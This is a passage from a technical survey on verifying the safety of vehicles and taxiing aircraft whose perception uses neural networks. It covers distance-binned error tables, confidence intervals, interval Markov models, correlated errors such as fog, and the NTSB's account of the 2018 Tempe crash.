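The braking example has a separate detection rate for each distance. If the engineers had only one overall rate, measured on equal numbers of images at the three distances, the miss rate would be about 0.217. The model would then give a collision probability of $0.217^3$, or about 0.010, which is two and a half times the correct figure of 0.004.

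Averaging can also make the car look safer than it is, because the result depends on the share of images taken at each distance. If 80% of the images were taken at short range and 10% at each of the other distances, the average miss rate would be 0.1 and the calculated collision probability would be 0.001, a quarter of the correct figure.

In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) make a separate confusion matrix for every 10 metres of distance, and the model switches from one to the next as the car approaches the crossing. They tested this with YOLOv3, a camera-based detector, on 85 street scenes from the public nuScenes data set. At low speeds, the separate matrices doubled the calculated probability that the car would obey its rules.

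The calculated probability doubled but was still only around 20%, even when the car's top speed was one square per step. The detector used a single camera and had been trained on a different set of images, and the model did not include tracking, which is software that follows an object from one image to the next. Badithela and colleagues chose the detector to demonstrate the method, and expected better detectors to give higher probabilities.

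The benefit of separate matrices also depends on the detector. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, repeats the experiment with PointPillars, a lidar detector. The confusion matrices show that PointPillars correctly identified 64% of pedestrians within 10 metres and 60% of those between 31 and 40 metres, so distance made little difference. For vehicles and other obstacles the drop was much larger, from 90% within 10 metres to 62% between 41 and 50 metres.

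### Error tables that match the safety rule

An ordinary confusion matrix counts every object separately. If five people are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds four, the matrix records a miss, although the car would stop anyway. The model makes this worse by multiplying the probabilities of detecting each person, as if the car needed to detect all of them.

Badithela and colleagues therefore replaced the objects with statements that the car's planning software acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian". Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 detected 31 of 152 individual pedestrians (20%). It recognised that a pedestrian was there in 22 of the 81 cases (27%) with pedestrians and no other objects in that range. The calculated probability of obeying the rules also rose.

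This approach can overstate the detector's accuracy. A lidar sees in all directions, so "there is a pedestrian within 10 metres" could be true because of somebody standing behind the car. If the detector finds that person but misses another in front, the matrix still records a success. The thesis chapter addresses this by dividing the surroundings into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and checking the statement for each patch.

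Within 10 metres of the car, PointPillars was right about places containing only pedestrians 72% of the time when the whole ring around the car counted as one place, and 65% of the time with the smaller patches. The calculated safety with patches fell between the results for individual objects and whole rings. The car and its detector were the same in all three cases, so the difference in the safety figures came from the choice of what to count.

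The calculation also works in reverse, from a safety target to a required detection rate. In one example from the thesis chapter, the target for obeying the pedestrian rule is $0.99(1-0.1d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the crossing, between 1 and 10 units. Simulations with different detection rates $T$ gave a lower bound on the probability of obeying the rule, $1.58T - 0.622$, for rates of at least 0.6. Setting this bound at or above the target gives

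$$T \geq 1.02 - 0.063d$$

The detector must find at least 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 71% at a distance of 5. A perception team could work towards these numbers without knowing anything about the controller. The target is lenient, since it allows the car to break the rule about half the time at a distance of 5. The chapter acknowledges that its calculated probabilities are far below the levels often expected of such systems, where the permitted chance of failure is between one in a million and one in a billion.

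### Modelling the camera or generating its images

An error table doesn't show why the network makes a mistake. Some researchers keep the network in the model and describe the images mathematically instead. Mitra and colleagues discuss NNLander-VeriF, a tool that uses the geometry of a pinhole camera to calculate what a runway looks like from each position of a landing aircraft. It expresses this geometry as a second neural network and attaches it to the one that flies the aircraft. A verification tool can then examine the combined network, whose input is the aircraft's position instead of an image. Each runway needs its own camera model.

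Another group built scenes from triangles, as in a computer game, and divided space into regions from which the camera would record exactly the same image. The network has to process only one image per region. However, the number of regions can be enormous, and scenes with up to 800 triangle edges already took about an hour. The group later made the method considerably faster by handling sets of similar images together.

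Real taxiways have stains, shadows and worn paint that are hard to describe with geometry, so in 2022 Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to produce the images. It consists of two neural networks, one that generates images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Katz and colleagues used the generator to turn the position of a taxiing aircraft into plausible camera images, then connected it to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has only a few inputs, which makes it small enough for existing tools to check.

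Such tools track every state the aircraft might be in, and round this set outwards at each step to keep the calculation manageable. After many steps, the set may be so large that it includes unsafe states the aircraft could never reach. As Mitra and colleagues report, Cai, Fan and Bak reduced this problem in 2024 by joining several steps into one large network and checking them together. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak addressed it in the same year with a continuous-time model.

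With a geometric model or an image generator, the verification tool checks whether any image in the model could lead to an unsafe state, so the guarantee does not involve probabilities. This is stronger than an average over test images, but it applies only to the images in the model. Katz and colleagues measured how well their generator covered the range of plausible images, but the guarantee excludes any real image that the generator could not produce. An error table can include such rare images if they appear in the test data, and it works for networks too large for verification tools.

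### Bounding risk without a finite list of states

The reachability equations need a finite list of states, but distance and speed vary continuously. A supermartingale certificate, or stochastic barrier certificate, avoids sorting them into categories by replacing the equations with inequalities. The engineer looks for a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next, so that $E[B(s') \mid s] \leq B(s)$. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s_0$ is then at most $B(s_0)$, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. In the braking example, an engineer could guess values of 0.01 for "far", 0.02 for "middle", 0.1 for "near", 1 for "collided" and 0 for "stopped". These values satisfy the inequality because $0.4 \times 0.02 \leq 0.01$, $0.2 \times 0.1 \leq 0.02$ and $0.05 \times 1 \leq 0.1$.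 The collision probability is therefore at most 0.01, and the engineer does not need to calculate its exact value, 0.004. For continuous states, $B$ may be a polynomial or a neural network, and a tool has to check the inequality over the whole range of states. If $B$ can increase by an average of up to $c$ per step, the bound for $N$ steps is $B(s_0) + cN$. Calculating the average requires the distribution of the noise, including the perception errors, and for a camera and a neural network that distribution has to come from data.

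## What if the error rates are known only from limited data?

Suppose the rules allow the braking car to hit at most one obstacle in 200, a collision probability of 0.005. Its network misses the obstacle 40% of the time at long range, 20% at medium range and 10% at short range. The true collision probability is $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.008$, so the car should fail. The engineers know the long-range and medium-range rates, but they must estimate the short-range rate from 40 test images. There is a 22% chance that the network misses the obstacle in no more than two of these images, in which case the estimated miss rate is at most 5%, the calculated collision probability is at most 0.004, and the car passes.

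A single best guess, such as this estimated miss rate, is called a point estimate. Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, warn that point estimates based on few observations can lead to invalid engineering decisions. They add that practitioners in medicine and civil engineering consider this risk unacceptable and use confidence intervals to limit it, but software engineers rarely take it into account.

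### No misses in 300 images

A confidence interval replaces the single guess with a range that contains the true rate with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The usual choice for counts of hits and misses is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It keeps every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If the network misses the obstacle in $k$ of $n$ images, the upper limit $\overline{p}$ is the miss rate at which so few misses would be just barely plausible:

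$$\Pr[\,\text{at most } k \text{ misses in } n \text{ images} \mid \overline{p}\,] = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, which is 0.05 for a confidence level of 95%. The lower limit is the miss rate at which the probability of seeing at least as many misses as were observed is $\delta/2$, the remaining half of $\delta$.

Engineers who decide in advance that they need only the upper limit can assign all of $\delta$ to it. Suppose they test 300 images and the network misses nothing. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. With 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1%. At that confidence level, $n$ images without a miss give an upper limit of roughly $3/n$, so showing that a network misses fewer than one obstacle in a million would take about three million images without a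 miss.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians often call "exact", is wider than necessary because for many true rates it contains the rate more often than the stated 95% of the time. Cleaveland and colleagues chose it because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Several popular alternatives reach 95% only on average over all possible rates, so they can fall short for a particular detector's rate.

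Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found in *What Are the Odds?* that most verification tools that learn from data relied on a cruder formula, Hoeffding's inequality. For 300 images without a miss, it gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 7%, seven times the Clopper–Pearson limit. They also found that Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower than the main alternatives when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, as a good detector's should be.

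### A zero count does not mean impossible

The taxiing network perceived none of its 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading, so the main model of Păsăreanu and colleagues gives this error a probability of 0.0. By the same calculation as before, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

Setting an error's probability to zero instead of 0.14% removes its transition from the Markov chain, so no run of the model includes that error, and the model checker can't find an accident that depends on it. At 0.14% per step, the error would have about a 4% chance of occurring at least once in 30 steps.

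More data lowers the upper limit on an error rate but never brings it to zero. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the consequence with a coin that is tossed forever. The probability that heads eventually comes up is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it is impossible, and a finite series of tails cannot settle which is true. A guarantee with no time limit therefore needs information from outside the data, either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability that holds for each of them. A guarantee over a fixed horizon needs only the upper limit.

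### Letting the model checker pick the worst rates

An interval Markov decision process stores a range for each transition instead of a single probability. For a state $s$, a choice $a$ and a next state $s'$, it records a lower limit $\underline{P}(s,a,s')$ and an upper limit $\overline{P}(s,a,s')$. The permitted sets of probabilities are those that respect every range and add up to one:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \Big\{\, p \;:\; \underline{P}(s,a,s') \leq p(s') \leq \overline{P}(s,a,s') \text{ for all } s', \ \sum_{s'} p(s') = 1 \Big\}$$

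The reachability equation for a state that is neither safe for good nor already unsafe becomes

$$x_s = \max_a \ \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \ \sum_{s'} p(s')\, x_{s'}$$

where $x_s$ is now the highest possible probability of ending up in an unsafe state. The first maximum covers unknowns such as the weather, and becomes a minimum for the controller's own choices. The second maximum covers the unknown error rates.

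To find the worst probabilities in a state, the model checker ranks the possible next states by risk and sets each probability to its lower limit. It then gives what is left to the riskiest next state until that reaches its upper limit, then to the second riskiest, and so on until the total is one. Suppose a network looking at a pedestrian can report a pedestrian, some other object or nothing:

| Network's report | Permitted probability | Collision risk afterwards | Worst-case probability |
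|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.6–0.8 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Other object | 0.1–0.3 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 0.05–0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. Of this, 0.15 goes to "nothing", which reaches its upper limit, and the remaining 0.1 goes to "other object". The worst-case risk is $0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or about 0.043.

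The model checker repeats this in every state, and it may pick a different rate each time the system returns to the same state. A real detector could not have the worst rate everywhere at once if its errors at different distances are linked. Ignoring such links can make the result more pessimistic than necessary, but never too optimistic.

Cleaveland and colleagues do not allow probability ranges to start at zero for any transition that can happen, because their model checking algorithms require the set of possible transitions to stay fixed. But the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is zero whenever the count is zero. According to Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, ranges that start at zero cause no trouble if the question is only how likely the system is to reach some state. For more complicated formulas, engineers who know that a transition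 is possible can replace the zero with a tiny positive number. For cases where they don't know whether it is possible, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* treats the problem as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent that sets the probabilities. The game can be exponentially larger than the original model.

### The braking car with uncertain detection rates

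With exactly known detection rates, the collision probability in the braking example was 0.004. Suppose instead that the engineers know only that the rates lie between 0.5 and 0.7 at long range, between 0.7 and 0.9 at medium range, and between 0.9 and 0.98 at short range. About a hundred test images at each distance would produce ranges of roughly this width. The calculation again runs backwards from the collision, once with the best rates and once with the worst:

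| State | Detection rate | Lowest collision probability | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9–0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.7–0.9 | $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$ | $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ |
| Far | 0.5–0.7 | $0.3 \times 0.002 = 0.0006$ | $0.5 \times 0.03 = 0.015$ |

The probability that the car hits an obstacle is between 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 67. The engineers have to use the higher figure in the guarantee, so they can promise only that the car stops safely with a probability of at least 0.985. The highest collision probability is 25 times the lowest because the uncertainties multiply, even though none of the three ranges looks especially wide. With ten times as many images and the same observed rates, the highest collision probability would fall from about 0.015 to about 0.006.

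### Sharing out the confidence

If each of the three ranges has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. This limit, called the union bound, holds whether or not the errors are related. To be 95% confident in the final result, the engineers have to divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the ranges. If they divide it evenly among 20 ranges, each can have at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong, which means a confidence level of 99.75%.

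Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.75% widens the range for the miss rate less than splitting the data does. For 300 images without a miss, the higher confidence level raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to 2%. When the miss rate is well away from zero, the range becomes about 50% wider. If the engineers divide a fixed set of images among 20 distances, each distance gets a twentieth of the images, which makes its range four or five times as wide as a single range based on all of them.

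Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that if the data for different states are independent, the engineers can multiply the confidence levels instead of adding the chances of error. Each of 20 ranges would then need 99.74% confidence instead of 99.75%, a negligible gain. Having fewer ranges helps more. When a detector can only detect or miss, one range covers both outcomes, and a state in which the car has already stopped needs no range.

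### Testing until the car passes

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the engineers decide how much data to collect before they see any results. Suppose a network misses 1% of obstacles and must make no mistakes on 300 images to pass a test. It has a 5% chance of passing. If the engineers retest it with 300 new images after each failure, it has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Adding the new images to the old ones makes a false pass less likely, but does not solve the problem.

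Kueffner and colleagues prove that this flaw affects the standard intervals, including Clopper–Pearson. If engineers keep collecting data and recalculating the interval, there are true rates that the interval is certain to exclude eventually. Many published methods for learning Markov decision processes similarly collect samples, calculate ranges, and collect more samples if the result is too imprecise, using the full confidence level each time. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that this invalidates the correctness proofs in most of the earlier work they reviewed.

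They solve the problem with confidence sequences, which give a new range after every sample. With the stated confidence, every one of these ranges contains the true rate, so engineers can stop sampling whenever they like. On standard benchmark models, this approach needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the only earlier method the researchers considered sound. The samples came from simulated models, not cameras, but the statistics would be the same for a detector whose errors are independent.

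### Building a conservative model of a detector

Cleaveland and colleagues combined these ideas into a method for detectors whose performance changes with distance. It has three steps.

They first divide the distances into bins, such as 30 to 35 metres and 35 to 40 metres. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of images.

They then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, using the union bound to set the confidence level.

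The final step is to widen each interval, because it describes only the average detection rate in the bin. Their simulated detector shows why this matters. Its detection rate at a distance of $x$ metres is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(x-35)}}$$

which is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. If a single bin covers this whole stretch and contains a very large number of evenly spread images, the interval shrinks to a narrow band around 0.5. It would then exclude the true rate at nearly every distance in the bin. Collecting more images would only make it narrower.

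To estimate this variation for a real detector, Cleaveland and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to all the data, a technique called logistic regression. The fitted curve serves as a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the detector. They calculate how much the curve changes within each bin,

$$\delta_s = \max_{x \in s} LR(x) - \min_{x \in s} LR(x)$$

and move both ends of the interval outwards by this amount. In the example, $\delta_s$ is about 0.24, so the band around 0.5 becomes a range from about 0.26 to 0.74, which contains all the true rates with room to spare.

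Narrow bins contain fewer images, which widens the Clopper–Pearson intervals, and they give the model checker more states to process. The detection rate varies more within wide bins, so their intervals must be enlarged more. The final range is narrowest at some intermediate width. An engineer who tries many widths and reports the most favourable result repeats the mistake of testing until the car passes, unless the confidence level holds jointly for all the widths tried.

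The main theorem concerns the complete closed loop. If the model of the controller and the dynamics is also conservative, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the data,

$$P_{\min}(\text{safe}) \leq P_{\text{true}}(\text{safe}) \leq P_{\max}(\text{safe})$$

where $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that the model allows. The unproved assumption about variation within each bin here means that $\delta_s$ must be at least as large as the true variation in the detection rate. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this was largely true in their experiments. But a logistic curve based on distance alone can only rise or only fall. If a detector had a blind spot around 20 metres and worked well on either side of it, the curve would smooth over the dip, and $\delta_s$ could be too small. The guarantee therefore depends partly on a judgement about the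 shape of the true curve, and the 95% does not include the chance that this judgement is wrong.

### Results in a driving simulator

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that used the object detector YOLO11 to watch for a stationary red Toyota Prius. To measure the detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times from about 210 metres away at a constant 6 metres per second, and recorded 181,000 perception results. They then ran the emergency braking system in another 500 runs, starting 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true probability of safety is between 0.30 and 0.38, with 95% confidence.

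They compared this measurement with the predictions of four models. Even the model with point estimates predicted a range of safety probabilities, because the model of the car's motion left some choices open.

| How the model sets the detection rates | Did its prediction agree with the measured safety? |
|---|---|
| Point estimate for each bin | Never |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals without enlargement | Only with narrow bins |
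| Confidence interval of the logistic curve | Not with narrow bins |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals with enlargement | At every bin width |

The results with the logistic curve's own confidence interval show that relying on a surrogate model can be unsafe when the model doesn't fit the true detection rates. This approach was almost perfect in an earlier test with the simulated detector, because the true rates followed a logistic curve exactly. It became unreliable with YOLO11, whose rates did not follow one. Cleaveland and colleagues' full method can tolerate a poorer fit because it uses the curve only to estimate changes within a bin.

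The difference in speed is a weakness of the experiment. The model's detection rates depend only on distance, so it assumes that a detector performs equally well at 6 and at 20 metres per second. This apparently did little harm in the simulator, but on a real road, a faster car gets blurrier images, and hard braking tilts the camera downwards. The 181,000 results also came from only 500 approaches, and consecutive images in an approach look much alike. The Clopper–Pearson formula treats every result as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

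The experiment is also limited by how unsafe the car was. It crashed two times out of three, so Cleaveland and colleagues could check their prediction with 500 runs, which would be too few to check a prediction of one crash in a million.

### When a safe car cannot pass

Wide ranges can make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe. Alasmari and colleagues give the example of a web server that must handle at least 92% of requests successfully. If the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 76% to 98%, engineers cannot yet tell whether it meets the requirement. Similarly, if the rules allowed the braking car a collision probability of up to 0.01, its true probability of 0.004 would be well within the limit. But with the ranges above, the engineers could show only that it is below 0.015.

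Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are quite conservative when the bins are wide. In the test with the simulated detector, they also tried only 70% of the calculated enlargement, and the predicted range still contained the true probability of safety. This suggests that the full enlargement is sometimes more than necessary, but the engineers could not tell when this is so for a detector whose true error rates are unknown.

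One remedy is to collect more data on the error rates that most affect the worst-case collision probability. If the engineers of the braking car knew the short-range detection rate exactly, that probability would fall from 0.015 to 0.0075. Knowing the long-range rate exactly would reduce it only to 0.012. The next batch of test images should therefore come from short range, unless short-range images are much more expensive to collect.

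Alasmari and colleagues' tool, VERACITY, automates this kind of decision. After each round of tests, it divides the next round's budget according to the cost of each test and how sensitive the result is to each uncertain rate. In a simulated example, a home-care system for patients with chronic illnesses relied on three online services whose failure rates were unknown. VERACITY needed a budget of 55,000 units to show that the system met its requirements, compared with 125,000 when the budget was split evenly. However, it recalculates its 95% intervals after every round and stops once they show whether the requirements are met, so it seems open to Kueffner and colleagues' objection, which confidence sequences could fix.

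Meggendorfer and colleagues needed up to 100 times fewer samples after replacing Hoeffding's inequality with narrower confidence intervals and ignoring transitions that cannot affect the answer.

Schnitzer and colleagues get narrower ranges from the same data by using known relationships between the error rates. Suppose the engineers of the braking car have good reason to believe that the miss rates at long, medium and short range are always in the proportion 8 to 4 to 1, because one unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the quality of the lens, affects all of them. The miss rates are then $8\theta$, $4\theta$ and $\theta$. The long-range data put $8\theta$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so $\theta$ must be between 0.0375 and 0.0625, which is narrower than the range of 0.02 to 0.1 from the short-range data. The worst-case collision probability becomes

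$$8\theta \times 4\theta \times \theta = 32 \times 0.0625^3 \approx 0.0078$$

or about half of what it was, without a single new image. Misses are common at long range, so the engineers can learn about $\theta$ there and apply the result at short range, where misses are rare.

The method can sometimes show that the assumed relationship is wrong. If no value of $\theta$ fits all three ranges, either the data were unusually misleading or the miss rates are not in that proportion. Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on models of aircraft, a Mars rover and several other systems, and got substantially narrower ranges than the usual approach gives. They did not test it on a camera or a neural network, where the relationships between error rates are much harder to establish.

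Cleaveland and colleagues suggest using more sophisticated surrogate models to avoid unnecessary enlargement, but leave this to future work. A more flexible curve could represent a blind spot that a logistic curve would miss. It could also fit random variation in the data as if it were a real change in the detection rate, which would make the ranges wider again.

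## What if errors occur together?

The braking car hits one obstacle in 250 if its three looks at the obstacle are independent. Now suppose there is fog on 10% of approaches, and it lasts for the whole approach:

| Distance | Miss rate in fog | Miss rate in clear air | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Near | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

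The averages are the same as before, so engineers who test the detector in a representative mix of weather will get the same error table. But the collision probability is now

$$0.1 \times (0.85 \times 0.74 \times 0.41) + 0.9 \times (0.35 \times 0.14 \times 0.01) \approx 0.026$$

The car hits one obstacle in 38, and 98% of the collisions happen in fog.

The cautious calculation with ranges doesn't account for this either, although all three average miss rates are still inside their ranges. Its highest collision probability was 0.015. Cars that get close to the obstacle without braking have already missed it twice, and 59% of them are in fog, compared with 10% of all approaches. Their miss rate at short range is therefore about 0.25, far above the 0.02 to 0.1 that the engineers measured on short-range images in general.

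Collecting more images would only make the engineers more confident in a wrong answer, because the ranges would shrink around the averages and the result would settle on 0.004. A confidence level accounts only for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, not for a model with the wrong structure.

Engineers who know only the average miss rates, and can't rule out any kind of dependence between misses, can guarantee that the collision probability is at most 0.05. A collision requires a miss at short range, so it can't be more likely than such a miss. This bound is about twelve times the collision probability when misses are independent.

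### Putting the cause into the model

One remedy is to add the weather to the state, so that "far" splits into "far in fog" and "far in clear air". Once the model includes the weather, earlier misses give no further information about the next one, and the Markov assumption holds again. The weather is a hidden variable because the car's controller can't observe it directly, although the model tracks it.

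If the engineers know that fog occurs on 10% of approaches, the model checker returns a collision probability of 0.026. If they leave the weather unspecified, it returns the figure for fog, 0.258. They can also model patchy fog. If there is a 20% chance between looks of entering a new stretch of road, where the weather is again foggy with probability 10%, the collision probability is about 0.020. It falls back to 0.004 only if the weather at each look is independent of the weather at the previous one.

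Broken equipment needs similar treatment, because it stays broken until somebody repairs it. Kölbl and Leue's *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (2018) gives each part of a driving system a working state and one or more failure states, with rates for moving between them. It assumes that perception software fails once in 10,000 hours on average and takes an average of 25 hours to repair, so the software would be out of action about 0.25% of the time. If the braking car had this fault on top of its original miss rates, its collision probability would rise from 0.004 to about 0.0065, because failed software misses the obstacle at all three distances. A model that applies the 0.25% independently at each look gives only 0.0042.

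Kölbl and Leue used their model to compare two designs for a car with a main computer and a backup. In both, a function switches to the backup's planned path when the main computer fails. If this function runs on a third, highly reliable computer, the car has a 1.3 in 100 million chance of losing its driving commands during an hour's drive. Running it on the backup computer makes this over 300 times more likely, at 4.3 in a million, because one undetected fault in that computer can then disable the whole system. The failure rates are assumptions, and the model leaves out the errors of neural networks, so the comparison between the designs is more useful than either number.

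### Learning how long errors last

Engineers can measure how long runs of errors last even when they don't know the cause. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built a perception error model, a program that takes the true positions of objects in a simulator and returns what the car would perceive. It treats detection as a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", so the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous frame was a miss. They estimated these chances by counting, as engineers do for a confusion matrix.

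Piazzoni and colleagues took the counts from 1,000 street scenes, each 20 seconds long, that they ran through Apollo's perception software. They fitted a separate chain for each zone around the vehicle and each of four levels of visibility, so a half-hidden car 30 metres ahead has different rates from a fully visible one beside the vehicle. Where a zone had little data, they pulled its rates towards those of neighbouring zones.

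The order of the errors can matter far more than their number. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten given consecutive frames is 1 in 10 billion. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or about 1 in 26. An ordinary accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo's driving software in a simulator with three of these error models: one for a camera, one for lidar and one for both together. In one test, a pedestrian stepped into the road. The car with only a camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but it could not avoid the pedestrian safely because its position estimates were too inaccurate for the software to predict the collision. All three versions were safer when a slow vehicle was also ahead,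 because the car drove more slowly.

The error model never produces false detections, and it can represent rain or fog only if they appear in the data. It also has a short memory. For the braking car in fog, a chain that depends only on the previous look would give a collision probability of about 0.017. That is much better than 0.004 but still well short of 0.026. Two misses in a row are stronger evidence of fog than one, but the chain uses only the most recent look.

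### Separate models for bright and dark taxiways

If engineers know which conditions matter and have data for each, they can build a model for each condition and combine the models. Watson, Alur and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, the network that helps steer the taxiing aircraft, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). They sorted its test images by lighting and found that it estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

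The typical error changed too. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet classified 964 of the bright images correctly and 44 as heading left. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as heading left.

Watson and colleagues made a separate error table and Markov chain for each kind of light. They define a scenario as one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, 20 in the case of the aircraft, and they condense each scenario into a summary with two parts. The matrix $A$ contains the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state without failing. The vector $b$ contains the probability of failing from each starting state. If scenario 2 follows scenario 1, the summary of the pair is

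$$A = A_1A_2 \qquad b = b_1 + A_1b_2$$

The equation for $b$ adds two possibilities: that the aircraft fails during scenario 1, and that it survives scenario 1 but fails during scenario 2, starting from wherever scenario 1 left it.

In a small example, a system in state X fails with probability 0.2, stays in X with probability 0.6 and moves to state Y with probability 0.2. From Y it fails with probability 0.1. If it starts in X and goes through the scenario twice, it fails with probability

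$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

Treating the two rounds as independent would give $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, because it ignores that some survivors have moved to a safer state.

Calculating the summaries for the aircraft took about 80 seconds. Watson and colleagues could then combine them in any order almost instantly. These are their results for two scenarios in a row, with an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and heading straight:

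| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images in one table | 30.7% |

Using a single table for all the images is equivalent to choosing the light at random before every step. It makes the aircraft look ten times as dangerous as it is in good light, but only slightly more than half as dangerous as it is in the dark. This would mislead anyone deciding whether to allow the system on a taxiway at noon or at dusk.

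The light often changes in ways that nobody can predict, so Watson and colleagues also proved a rule that covers any order of conditions. The engineer looks for a requirement $\phi$ on where the aircraft is likely to be at the start of a scenario. It has to work for every scenario: if $\phi$ holds at the start, the aircraft fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and if it survives, $\phi$ holds again at the end. The probability of failure over $k$ scenarios is then at most

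$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

whatever their order. The proof is short. The aircraft survives each scenario with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, regardless of what came before, so these probabilities can be multiplied even though the errors depend on the light.

For an aircraft that may meet bright and dark conditions in any order, there is a requirement that works with $\varepsilon = 0.306$. The bound is about 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. It applies only if the aircraft's starting position satisfies the requirement, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. In constant bright light, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ works, and the bound for ten scenarios is less than 0.1.

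They repeated the analysis for a simulated model racing car with lidar, using track sections as the conditions. On straight sections alone, they could prove that the car never fails, however long the track. For tracks made of right turns and straight sections, the smallest $\varepsilon$ they found was 0.13. Adding left turns raised it to 0.74, which makes the bound almost useless, but the developers can see from the increase that left turns need work.

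Watson and colleagues warn readers to take the failure probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are highly simplified. The models still treat errors at different steps as independent within each kind of light. If a long shadow confuses the network for ten steps on a dark taxiway, the same problem arises as with fog, on a smaller scale. The conditions can come in any order, but each must last for a whole scenario.

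### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. There was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had perceived in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
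|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
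| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her well before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever its classification changed, it also discarded her previous positions. Without them it couldn't detect her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification then held for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Neither prediction had her walking into the car's path.

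A model that draws a new classification from a confusion matrix at every step would not capture this problem, because in it a change from "vehicle" to "unknown object" only replaces one wrong label with another. In the real car, the change also erased the information that the software needed to predict her path, so one error led to the next. To represent this, the model's state has to include how long the software has kept its current classification.

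The car still had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before the impact. It was about 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and at its software's braking limit it needed roughly 30 metres to stop once the brakes were fully on. But the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The person supervising the car was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The changing classifications were therefore only part of what went wrong. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

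The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. All of them fed the same software for classifying objects and predicting their paths, so the extra sensors gave no protection against a flaw in that software.

### Two sensors and one cause

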